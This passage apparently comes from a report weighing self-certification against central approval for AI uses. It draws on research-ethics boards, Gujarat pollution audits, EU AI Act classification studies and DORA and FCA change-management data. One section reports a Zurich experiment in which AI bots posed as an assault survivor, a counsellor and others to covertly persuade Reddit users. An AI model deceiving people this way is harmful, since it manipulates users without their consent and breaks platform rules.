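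Wrongly claiming an exemption is the more serious error, because it may put people at risk, while wrongly asking for a review mostly loses time. The association doesn't say how many of the 50 disagreements were of each kind. In some, the form probably exempted studies that needed review, because it did not screen properly for sensitive information, such as reports of crime or drug abuse, in studies that might identify the people involved. In the 10 or so stricter-rule cases, the university probably also required a review that the form did not.

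The form could also agree with the IRBs on most studies and still miss most of those that need review. Suppose the IRBs thought 60 of the 264 studies needed review, and 45 of the 50 disagreements were over studies that the form exempted but the IRBs would have reviewed. The form would then have caught only 15 of the 60, or 25%, while agreeing with the IRBs on 81% of all studies. The real figures could be much better, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether they are. The IRBs' own decisions are also an imperfect standard, since boards often disagree with each other.

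The pilot gave researchers little reason to lie, because an IRB reviewed every study anyway. Temple University's *IRB Wizard* describes a version in which researchers received an "unofficial determination" and copied its code into their ordinary application. They might have answered less carefully, or less honestly, if a favourable result had let them start work immediately.

After the pilot, the partnership limited the form to surveys, interviews, classroom research and existing data. It also moved the disqualifying questions to the start and added new ones. Studies that collect identifying details along with information on subjects such as mental illness, immigration status or personal finances now go to the IRB. Iowa State University's *IRB Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) describes a similar system, already in use, that automatically certifies simple projects such as an anonymous survey or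 a taste test of ordinary food. Researchers may begin once they receive the written certification.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how people report when they gain from a false answer comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures waste water and emissions. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

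A plant could hire whichever auditor would give it a good report, though this was not strictly self-certification, because an outsider signed the report. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so presumably many auditors never took all the measurements. A team that picks its own peer reviewer for an AI agent has some of the same freedom, as does a vendor that pays for its own safety certificate.

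Duflo and colleagues chose about half the plants at random and put them under new rules for two years. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

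At the plants that stayed under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit. When the engineers repeated the measurements, 59% were over. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Auditors seem to have written down numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

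Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old rules falsely showed that the plant was within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Auditors working under the old rules reported about 35% as many violations as the engineers found, compared with about 86% under the new rules. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they too reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't be due only to the new rules attracting more honest firms.

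About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of the difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator responded to a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. A company that audits its teams' AI declarations but does nothing about the false ones probably won't change the teams' behavior much.

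Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they could not separate the effects of random assignment, central pay and repeat measurements. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, although they did not randomise it. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, repeat measurements would do less if auditors still had to please the plant to be hired again. An organisation that copied only the 20% repeat measurements could easily get a smaller benefit.

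In the deterrence example, the penalty had to be more than six times the gain from lying when 20% of cases were audited. The explicit penalty in Gujarat was much milder. The least accurate auditors lost only a third of the top fee, though they may also have feared losing their licences. This milder penalty may have been enough because the new rules also removed most of the gain from lying. The regulator assigned and paid the auditors, so they had no client to keep happy. A company could similarly choose an AI agent's peer reviewer at random, instead of letting the team nominate a colleague who owes it a favour.

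Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits. Checking AI declarations could cost more or less, depending on how specific the conditions are.

### Agreement about the risk of an AI use

An AI gate often depends on a judgement, such as whether a use is high-risk. Honest people may disagree about that, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. Most of the research on this concerns the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses, imposes heavy duties on high-risk ones and regulates the rest less strictly.

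appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) sorted more than 100 business systems under a draft of the EU AI Act. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk. For the other 40%, it was unclear whether they were high-risk.

Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, tested whether a better form would help people classify AI uses by risk. They asked participants to classify eight uses from the text of the draft law, and then with a decision tree of 20 questions. Participants without legal training were faster and more accurate with the tree, though practice may explain part of the gain because they had already seen the cases once. The researchers were themselves unsure of some answers, and their answer key gave two possible risk classes each for a social robot that helps to treat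 children with autism and for software that transcribes speech.

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) later studied self-classification at work by giving an online form to 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. They watched 11 of the employees classify real AI systems from their own work, and the other 67 used the form alone. Of those 67, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. The most common complaint was about a question that depended on knowing whether any of 20 other EU laws required an outside assessment of their product.

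Schnitzer and colleagues saw people misclassify systems in several ways, though they did not measure how many answers were right. When asked whether their system was meant for a banned purpose, some participants thought instead about how someone might misuse it. That mistake would tend to block harmless systems. Others could have missed a real danger, because the AI Act defines a "safety component" differently from the machinery law that some engineers already know.

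Only 9% of the 67 participants clicked the button for an expert's contact details, although in the survey afterwards they rated access to an expert more highly than any other kind of support. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that people who are unsure may carry on with an answer that could be wrong. An "ask if in doubt" instruction on a self-certification form may therefore catch few honest mistakes. The form could instead refer a team to an expert automatically when the team's answers conflict, much as the software in the exempt-research pilot did.

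Experts disagree as well. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) asked lawyers, law graduates and law students to judge whether 120 fictional high-risk systems complied with particular articles of the AI Act. Three people read each system's documents and scored its compliance from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed most about a credit-scoring system, which received a 1 and two 5s.

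Much of the disagreement came from two people, one who leaned about 0.9 points towards severity and another who leaned 0.6 points towards leniency. Without them, agreement rises to 0.79. The refund agent's chance of approval at a central office could likewise depend on who reads the file. Under self-certification, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same honest declaration.

Narrower conditions should help with both problems. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people independently sorted 87 AI Act requirements into categories. Agreement between pairs ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. It was highest for plain duties to keep documents and lowest where people had to use their own knowledge to spot risks specific to AI. The study covered legal requirements rather than AI uses, but the pattern probably carries over, since two people are more likely to agree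 on whether a log exists than on whether a risk is acceptable.

Some organisations may want to let an AI model do the judging. Marino and colleagues gave ten models the same 120 files and compared each model's scores with the median of the three human scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median on all but 7 files. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 54% of the systems above the median and only 2% below it, so it would have been far too lenient for deciding approvals. Telling another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh reduced its leniency but made its scores less accurate overall. Newer models have replaced all of these and may do better.

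Models have also sorted uses into the Act's risk classes. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reports a score of 0.85 for identifying high-risk scenarios, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. The model confused limited-risk and minimal-risk uses more easily, but that mistake is less serious for a company.

The task is easier in these tests than it would be in a company. A model wrote the documents in *AIReg-Bench*, and no team had a stake in the result. A real team that wants its agent approved can choose what to leave out of the documents it submits.

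### Delay and bypass

A few results from these experiments are relevant to delay and bypass, but none of the experiments randomly assigned teams to self-certification or central approval and then measured how long they waited or how many avoided the process.

In the exempt-research pilot, researchers finished the form in less than 15 minutes on average. At a live demonstration of the revised version, a researcher learned in under 4 minutes that a project did not qualify. The association doesn't report how long the IRBs spent on the same studies, so the time saved is unknown.

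Universities that reduced review report large savings. In the National Academies' *Purview and Roles of Institutional Review Boards*, a speaker named Brako says that the University of Michigan's projects avoided about 1,000 reviews in two years and that audits found no problems. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of audits. If there were thirty, as many as one project in ten could still have problems.

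*Self-Certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* describes a form that lets hospital staff certify that a project is quality improvement rather than research and so needs no ethics review. Formal submissions to the institutional review board fell sharply. Staff may have stopped submitting projects that needed no review, but some may also have certified projects that did need it.

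GAO's investigation also hints that quick decisions appeal to companies. The investigators advertised one of their fake boards with the slogan "Fast Approval!", and six real companies got in touch. One sent documents to add a clinic to an ongoing trial that involved invasive surgery. Because the trial was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, the fake board could have approved the new clinic without registering with any federal agency. The companies may have been interested for other reasons, such as price, and GAO turned the trial away without finding out.

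Only the Gujarat study measured bypass. On paper, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, but about 30% of plants filed nothing in a given year, and the new rules made no clear difference to that share. Some of these plants had closed or were not subject to the requirement. If all of them should have filed, and they broke the limits as often as the other plants, the share of violations detected falls from 86% to about 60% under the new rules and from 35% to about 25% under the old ones.

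The true figures may be lower still, because the dirtiest plants seem to have been the most likely not to file reports. When Duflo and colleagues looked only at plants that had filed, the difference in pollution between the old and new rules shrank and could have been due to chance. They take this as a sign that especially dirty plants under the old rules were not filing.

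## Studies of research ethics committees at work

Experiments on ethics committees are rare. Most of what researchers know about them comes from ordinary records, such as application dates, minutes and approval letters, and from surveys of members. These sources are good evidence of how long approval takes and how often committees disagree. They are much weaker evidence of missed dangers, because nobody knows which approved studies were dangerous, and they leave out research that nobody submitted.

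Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, collected 43 empirical studies of American boards. The studies showed that boards vary a lot in how they apply the same federal rules. They contained almost nothing on whether board review makes research participants safer.

Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, searched more widely and found the same gap across 198 studies, mostly from North America and Europe. Sixteen of them discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none gave a working definition of either. None was a controlled trial of review procedures. Of the 92 papers that used surveys, 63 questioned board members and only 4 questioned research participants.

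Rosenfeld (2020) gives part of the reason in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*. Anyone can calculate the average time from submission to decision, but people can't judge the decisions until they agree on what a good one is. An AI approval office will probably have the same problem, because its ticketing system records turnaround automatically while nobody records whether its decisions were right.

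### One protocol, 66 hospitals

When many boards review the same plan, differences in their answers must come from the boards and their rules. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison using a large study of traumatic brain injury that needed approval for 66 centres in 18 countries. The brain injury study tested no treatment but collected brain scans, blood samples and DNA.

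No board rejected it. The median time to approval was 114 days. Centres in Serbia and Romania had approval after one day, while a centre in the UK waited 535 days.

The boards disagreed on what kind of study it was. Fourteen countries classified it as observational, France and Hungary classified it as interventional, meaning it does something to patients beyond observing them, and the Netherlands and Serbia chose a mixture of the two. Some boards asked how patients or their relatives would give consent, and others asked about the choice of patients, the MRI scans or the blood samples. Eight countries approved the plan in the first round, while four needed three rounds.

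Approval took a median of 138 days where researchers applied to a national board or network, and 50 days where they applied to independent local boards. Both routes count as central approval in this report, because both kinds of board are separate from the research team. The difference may have little to do with how the boards were organised, because only ten centres with known times used the local route, and none of them shared a country with centres that used the other route.

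Among countries with national boards or networks, the median approval time was 98 days where one approval covered every hospital in the country. It was 189 days where boards at the other hospitals then examined the whole protocol again, and 104 days where they mainly checked whether their hospital could carry out the study. These countries differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that a multinational company could save a lot of time by approving an AI agent once and asking its subsidiaries to check only local matters, such as language and employment law.

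Boards within one country can also make conflicting demands. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed a quality improvement study through the boards of 14 American sites. Twelve boards used a faster "expedited" procedure, and two discussed the study at a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites required documented consent from participants.

The brain injury study was presumably sound, so it provides evidence about boards delaying or wrongly blocking research, but not about how many dangerous studies the same boards would have approved.

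### Where the time goes

Much of the delay in research review happens outside the queue for a reviewer, which is the only wait the simple queueing model counts. In the 14-site study, local researchers took an average of 45 days to submit their applications, and the boards then took 14 days to approve them. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and differing interpretations of the regulations delayed the researchers. A board's own records would have shown only the 14 days. Self-certification would remove the board's 14 days but might not the researchers' 45, because a team has to interpret the same rules before it can sign a declaration.

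Poor applications also cause delay. Relias Media's *Quality Improvement Project Reveals Reasons for Long IRB Approval Process* describes an analysis of board minutes for 33 protocols that needed at least two full-board reviews before their approval in 2019. The researchers also looked at 244 protocols approved faster. Elaine Larson of Columbia University, one of the researchers, attributes most delays to applicants who do not describe their research adequately. Some consent forms made no sense to people without medical training, and some applications were unclear about risks, costs or the study's length.

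The boards caused some of the delay themselves. Their letters could be hard to understand, and some reviewers raised problems on the second or third reading that they had missed on the first.

The minutes record the board's account, and the lead author was an intern in a Columbia office that oversees human research, so applicants might assign the blame differently. All 33 protocols were eventually approved, so the sample excludes applicants who gave up.

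The analysis also doesn't show that the time was wasted. A long argument over jargon may help patients understand what could happen to them. Sending back a vague request could likewise be useful for an AI office. A team that can't explain where its refund agent stores customer data may just write badly, or it may never have thought about the question, and the office has to ask to find out.

Extra reviewers add time too. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* covers more than 800 clinical trials on five campuses that follow the same policies. On three campuses, 15% of trials needed three or more side reviews by other committees, and the median approval time was 58 days. On the other two, half the trials needed that many, and the median was 85 days. The campuses also differed when only large late-stage trials were compared, so a harder mix of trials probably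 doesn't fully explain the gap. The researchers suspect that the campuses interpreted the shared policies differently.

Some of this delay is easy to remove. *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board* describes a committee that took a median of 53 days to review late-stage, company-funded trials, longer than its neighbours. It was repeating the scientific review, although the FDA had already examined the protocols and nobody could change them. After its chair received training and figures on the committee's speed, its times matched those of the others. An AI office could look for similar duplication, such as privacy, security and legal teams each reading the same vendor contract.

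### A burden of unknown size

Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, drew on 52 studies to try to add up the burdens of review. They counted something as a burden only if it added nothing to the protection of participants.

The studies showed that waiting for approval delayed some projects, and that boards reviewing identical protocols sometimes asked for different and even competing changes. Some boards also made decisions that conflicted with federal guidance. Silberman and Kahn concluded that the burden is real but that the evidence is too limited to estimate its size or guide reform. They made an exception for research at several sites, where review by several local boards is likely to be burdensome.

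This definition helps to explain why the total is so hard to estimate. Whether a delay was a burden depends on whether it added any protection, and hardly anyone has measured that. If an AI office takes 20 days to review a refund agent, the company loses 20 days of use, which is a burden if the review changes nothing but worthwhile if it reveals that the agent can empty a customer's account.

### Inspections that don't measure protection

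In the United States, the FDA and the health department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) oversee about 2,300 research ethics committees, known as institutional review boards. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), neither agency has assessed how well the boards' reviews protect people, although official bodies have recommended finding a way to do so since 1998.

The agencies do inspect boards for compliance. OHRP averaged seven inspections a year from 2010 to 2021. At that rate, it would need more than 220 years to visit each of the 1,600 or so organisations whose boards review research that the department supports. OHRP officials said their recent routine inspections had found no major systemic problems, but GAO noted that this could be because OHRP did so few inspections. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year.

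Penalties were also rare. Over those 12 years, the FDA restricted the work of eight boards, and OHRP restricted none. If a board has a 1% chance of being inspected, and an inspector has an 80% chance of noticing a violation, then under the deterrence formula used earlier for false declarations, the penalty must be more than 125 times what the board gains by breaking the rules.

GAO accepts that protection is hard to measure. No validated measure exists, and the boards' contribution is difficult to isolate because they share the job with researchers, sponsors and institutions. When federal agencies revised their research rules, they considered a national database of medical problems that participants suffer during studies, but dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the figures would be a valid measure. As substitutes, GAO suggested having experts audit board meetings, giving boards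 mock protocols that contain ethical problems to find, and surveying board members, researchers and participants.

The lack of a measure matters more as commercial review grows. Independent boards, like the three in GAO's undercover test, reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Some policymakers worry that a profit motive could lead such boards to put volume ahead of care. Payment by the inspected plants seemed to corrupt the pollution auditors in Gujarat, but nobody can say whether payment has a similar effect on these boards.

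SACHRP (2023), the health department's advisory committee on human research protections, responded to GAO that October. For the short term it recommended more money for inspections, better training for board members and staff, and wider use of certification and accreditation. It also wanted grants for research into better measures. The committee conceded that its short-term measures are proxies, since a well-trained member, for example, can still be too overworked to do the job properly. Inspectors tend to check whether enough members attended a meeting or whether a consent form has the required elements, and are unlikely to conclude that a board misjudged the balance of risks and benefits.

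SACHRP also considered whether someone could assess a board's "reasonableness". A reasonable board would explain its decisions, treat similar cases alike and consult the communities that a study affects. Even its critics could see its point of view. The committee admitted that reasonableness would be very difficult to measure consistently. It also considered surveying participants, but most of them know little about the boards. It warned that any measure could distort a board's work, as when schools teach to a test.

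The committee's proposed standards do not include mock protocols, although these come closest to estimating a detection rate. GAO's own undercover test was a small version of this method. An AI office could do the same fairly cheaply by adding invented requests to its queue. If some were dangerous and others harmless, the office could estimate how often it approves dangerous requests and how often it blocks harmless ones.

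### Documented costs and unmeasured benefits

Critics of ethics review argue that there is documented evidence of its drawbacks but not of its benefits. The brain injury study fits this argument, since centres waited a median of nearly four months for approval and no board refused it. But most researchers studying ethics review never looked for benefits, so the lack of documented benefits is weak evidence that there are none.

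Defenders of the boards reply that prevented harm can't be observed. SACHRP writes that the abuses of earlier decades seem, anecdotally, to have ended or at least lessened, but it can't say how much the boards contributed. Better-educated researchers and greater openness could also explain the change. Separating these causes would take a randomised trial or something like it.

Such a trial might be impossibly large. If review halved the share of studies that cause serious harm, from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 23,500 studies with review and another 23,500 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. GAO counted just over 21,000 registered clinical studies recruiting in the United States in October 2022. A committee could therefore go for decades without statistical proof of whether it is very valuable or useless, so the defenders need evidence on something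 easier to observe, such as how often boards find planted problems or how often independent experts think a board's changes mattered.

Another defence is that applicants design safer studies because they expect a board to read the plan. This is plausible, and approval statistics would not show it because the improvement comes before submission. But there is little evidence for it. Nicholls and colleagues had no controlled trials among their 198 studies, and so none that compared plans written with and without the expectation of review. The minutes of the 33 slow protocols are weak evidence against it, since some applicants who knew that a board would read their plans still did too little to protect participants' safety. But those were the protocols that had run into trouble, and the effect could be much stronger among the rest.

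Even if deterrence works, it isn't clearly a reason to prefer approval in advance. Expecting an audit might make a team just as careful, as it seems to have made the auditors in Gujarat, and the team would not have to wait. The prospect of review can also deter good work. A researcher may drop a harmless survey to avoid months of forms, and that is as hard to detect as the dropping of a dangerous trial.

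Defenders of the American system argue that it grew out of real abuse. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began enrolling hundreds of African American men in a study at Tuskegee of how untreated syphilis develops. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men with syphilis until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. Two years later Congress required institutions to set up review boards if they applied to the health department for grants for research on people.

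Tuskegee is strong evidence against leaving researchers to judge their own work unchecked, but weaker evidence about which check works. In 1953 the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines to protect research subjects, and in 1966 it extended them to the institutions it funded, yet the study continued for another six years. Journalists ended it by making it public, so publishing a register of declarations could also offer some protection, even without a committee.

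### AI bots on Reddit

Some committees can advise on a study but not refuse it. This was true of the University of Zurich committee that reviewed an experiment in covert persuasion by AI. According to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. It took place in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it.

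Researchers used bots on Reddit to test whether AI could change people's minds on contentious subjects. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots posted more than a thousand comments. They posed as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The users did not know they were in an experiment. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that researchers have to inform participants of the risks, even low ones.

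After the experiment became public, Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval but had given the principal investigator a warning. Reddit made formal legal demands of the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

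The ethics committee had reviewed the experiment about a year earlier, in April 2024, as one of four studies in a larger project, a university spokesperson told Retraction Watch. According to Swissinfo, it was the only one of the four to use AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But the committee's opinions are not legally binding, and the university said that the researchers were responsible for their own work. The researchers went ahead without users' consent and broke the platform's rules.

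The committee spotted the problem but did not stop it. The researchers had to submit a plan for review, which carried some of the burden of central approval, but the committee had no veto. The process also left people confused about who was responsible, and the university could call the study approved while calling the committee's advice optional. One scandal can't show how often researchers ignore such advice, because nobody reports the cases in which they follow it.

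A binding committee could have withheld approval until the researchers showed that the forum's moderators had agreed. A self-certification form might also have worked if it had turned the committee's third piece of advice into a condition, requiring the researchers to declare that the experiment complied with the platform's rules. An auditor could have checked that declaration before the first bot posted a comment.

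## Surveys and incident records on software change approval

Failed software changes are easier to count than harmful studies because many firms log both the changes and the outages they cause. Change advisory boards therefore offer better evidence than ethics committees on whether central approval prevents failures. Most of this evidence comes from surveys of software workers and a British regulator's review of about a million changes.

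### How the surveys measure software delivery

The best-known surveys come from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that Google acquired in 2018. In DevOps, the people who write software share responsibility for running it. DORA's founders, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, had earlier helped produce Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, which analysed more than 9,200 responses from 110 countries. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* drew on almost 1,000 responses.

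The programme uses four main measures. *Deployment frequency* is how often a team puts new code into live use, and *lead time* is how long code takes to go live after a developer submits it. *Change fail rate* is the percentage of changes that degrade the service and need fixing. *Restore time* is how long the team takes to get the service working again.

In 2019, DORA used these measures to sort respondents into four groups. The elite group, 20% of respondents, released code several times a day with a lead time of less than a day, and at most 15% of its changes failed. The low performers, 12%, released code between once a month and once every six months, and 46% to 60% of their changes failed.

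For an organisation choosing how to control the adoption of AI tools, lead time is a fair measure of delay, and fail rate is a rough measure of the dangers a control misses. None of the four measures captures wrongly blocked changes, because a change that a board refuses never reaches live use and so counts as neither a success nor a failure.

### The finding from 2014 to 2019

The 2014 State of DevOps Report compared teams that needed outside approval, for example from a change board, with teams that relied on peer review. Teams that needed outside approval released less often and had longer lead times. Outside approval made no difference to restore times and had only a "negligible effect on reducing failed changes". Humble wrote in Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is Here!* (2014) that it did "almost nothing to improve stability".

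This is weaker evidence against boards than it seems, because the fail rate in that survey did not correlate with any specific practice, not even automated testing. The survey probably measured failure too crudely to detect an effect, since it is hard to believe that nothing the teams did affected how often their changes failed. Puppet Labs also left the fail rate out of its overall performance score because it did not correlate with the other three measures.

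*Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, reports that outside approval was correlated with worse lead times, deployment frequency and restore times, but not with the change failure rate. The book calls outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". The passage is quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

*Management Practices for Software*, a set of study notes on the book, lists the four approval arrangements that the survey compared. Teams performed worse if every change needed outside approval, and better if they used peer review or had no approval process. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes made no significant difference.

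In DORA's 2019 survey, respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes. Respondents who knew the steps in the approval process and were confident of getting a timely answer were 1.8 times more likely to be in the elite group. DORA again found no evidence that formal approval was associated with lower fail rates.

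The difference is smaller than it may seem from the 2.6 figure. Low performers made up 12% of all respondents. If half of the respondents worked under formal approval, about 17% of that half would be low performers, compared with about 7% of the other half. More than four in five respondents with formal approval would still not be low performers.

DORA also tested one explanation for how boards might cause failures, and the data supported it. If every release needs approval, teams may save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which can go wrong in more ways. A team with an AI agent could react to a slow approval office in the same way, by asking for several new permissions at once.

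One sentence in the 2019 report seems to contradict the rest. It says earlier research found heavyweight approval to be "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means that organisations with boards had fewer failures. The footnote cites the 2014 report, which found only a negligible effect. But the next paragraph of the 2019 report cites the same source as evidence that formal approval was not associated with lower failure rates.

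The confusion may come from how DORA scores failure. Its scale runs from 1 for the worst failure rates to 6 for the best, so a negative correlation with the score would mean more failures. *Accelerate* has a similar problem. It describes outside approval as "negatively correlated" with lead time, which would literally mean faster delivery, but then says that approval slows delivery. The 2014 report did not find more failures either. The safest reading is that the surveys found no direct link between approval boards and failure rates.

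### Whether boards cause poor performance

The 2019 report often describes its correlations as effects, using words such as "drives" and "impacts". But the survey asked people about their approval process and their performance at the same time, so it can't show which came first. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so some low performers may have had an approval board because they were already struggling.

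Old technology could produce the same pattern. A bank that runs its payments on decades-old software is likely to release slowly, have trouble with changes and keep an approval board. DORA's analysis accounts for industry and for whether a firm has at least 5,000 employees, but not for the age of its systems. The link between change approval and performance was statistically significant in the 2019 model, but the evidence for it was weaker than for most of the model's other links.

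DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and acknowledges that they probably came from organisations familiar with DevOps. Supporters of DevOps tend to dislike change boards, and some may have rated an employer more harshly for having one. Toby Weston of Deutsche Bank, who describes running the survey there in the Team Topologies article, worried that experienced teams might judge themselves more critically than beginners do, which would hide differences between good and bad teams.

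The evidence is weakest on the change failure rate, the measure that matters most for dangerous uses of AI. The best answer on DORA's scale covers 0% to 15%, so a firm whose approval board cut its rate from 10% to 2% would give the same answer before and after.

An average fail rate also counts a brief slowdown the same as the loss of every customer's records. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 changes a year and 50 of them fail, one disastrously. A board that prevented half of such disasters over time, and no other failures, would cut the average fail rate from 5% to 4.95%. A survey like DORA's could not detect a change that small, yet preventing the disasters might be worth more than everything else the board does.

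Batch size distorts the comparison too. If each of ten small changes has a 2% chance of failing, a release that bundles all ten has about an 18% chance of failing, so the firm would report a fail rate nine times as high for the same code. This could make boards look worse than they are if organisations with boards release larger batches. If those organisations don't report higher fail rates, their boards may be catching some faulty changes.

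The evidence on delay is stronger, partly because the mechanism is simple. A change that has to wait for a meeting goes live later. A Morgan Stanley executive quoted in a Team Topologies article describes an engineer who recorded 81 steps to create and approve the paperwork for one line of code. Even half as many would be a lot, though the example may be unusually bad, since one of the article's authors runs a company that sells tools for managing software changes.

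### Peer review is not self-certification

Even if boards do nothing for safety, it doesn't follow that teams should certify their own work. The 2019 report accepts that no individual should control a change from start to finish. It recommends that another team member approve every change and that software test it automatically. It also suggests fixed limits that apply even to approved changes, such as blocking any change that raises computing costs above a threshold. A £50 refund limit would work the same way if the payment system enforced it.

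Teams with no approval process are the closest group to self-certification, and they performed well according to the study notes on *Accelerate*. But the 2014 performance score left out failures. If the book's score did too, these teams released code and recovered from failures quickly, but may have had as many failures as other teams. They also made no declarations, so their results can't show whether declarations work. Some of them may also have had excellent automated tests that caught most of the problems a reviewer would have caught.

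Other surveys also suggest that the type of control matters. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management correlated strongly with better availability, meaning services were running more of the time. Sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, did not correlate with availability, business results or the fail rate. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report* found the most effective change management at firms with more automation and less rigid approval. But people may call a process "effective" because their releases go well, which would make any correlation between effectiveness and good results partly circular.

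DORA's current guidance recommends that teams flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. The board still helps teams coordinate and weighs in on major business decisions, such as whether to accept more risk to launch sooner. The guidance warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. A central AI office has the same problem when it reviews an agent it has never seen at work.

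Peer review can also slow delivery. Between 2018 and 2019, the lead time of DORA's best performers rose from less than an hour to between an hour and a day, and DORA suggested that heavier code review and approval might be one reason. AI coding tools are likely to add to reviewers' workload. If they let each engineer submit twice as many changes, both the board and the peer reviewers will have twice as much to read.

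### A million changes at financial firms

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had better data on failures than the surveys did. According to *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, the regulator analysed over a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019. The FCA also sent questionnaires, including a confidential one for company boards, and held workshops with the industry.

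According to Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*, 1.6% of the changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes and 1.5% of emergency changes. All three rates would fall within the best band on DORA's scale, so DORA's survey could not have distinguished between these kinds of change. About 14% of the incidents, or around 80 per firm, affected customers.

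Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) quotes the regulator's finding that changes caused 7.4% of all incidents that affected customers, but 24% of those that firms classed as high severity. An organisation that judged its approval process by the number of incidents would therefore underestimate the harm from bad changes.

Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected no changes all year. Major changes were still about twice as likely as others to cause an incident. Participants in the FCA's workshops blamed the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of splitting them into smaller parts. Because firms send boards the most difficult changes, and the incident rate without the boards is unknown, these figures don't show whether boards make changes riskier or safer.

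Emergency changes failed slightly less often than other changes, even though firms often make them in a hurry and without the usual checks. This may be because the usual checks add little or, as the FCA suggested, because staff are more alert to risk in an emergency. The FCA also pointed out that an incident may already be open when an emergency change goes in. Staff could then record a failed fix under that incident, which would make emergency changes look safer than they are.

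The review also contains some evidence for formal control. A smaller share of changes caused incidents at firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for over a year than at firms with newer arrangements. The FCA concluded that changes are more successful at firms with strong governance and risk management.

This comparison covered few firms. The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change* gives an average of 35,000 changes per firm, so a million changes implies about 30 firms. With so few, chance could easily produce a correlation. Firms may also replace their governance after a bad year, in which case the new arrangements result from the trouble rather than cause it. "Governance" also covers much more than a board's power of veto.

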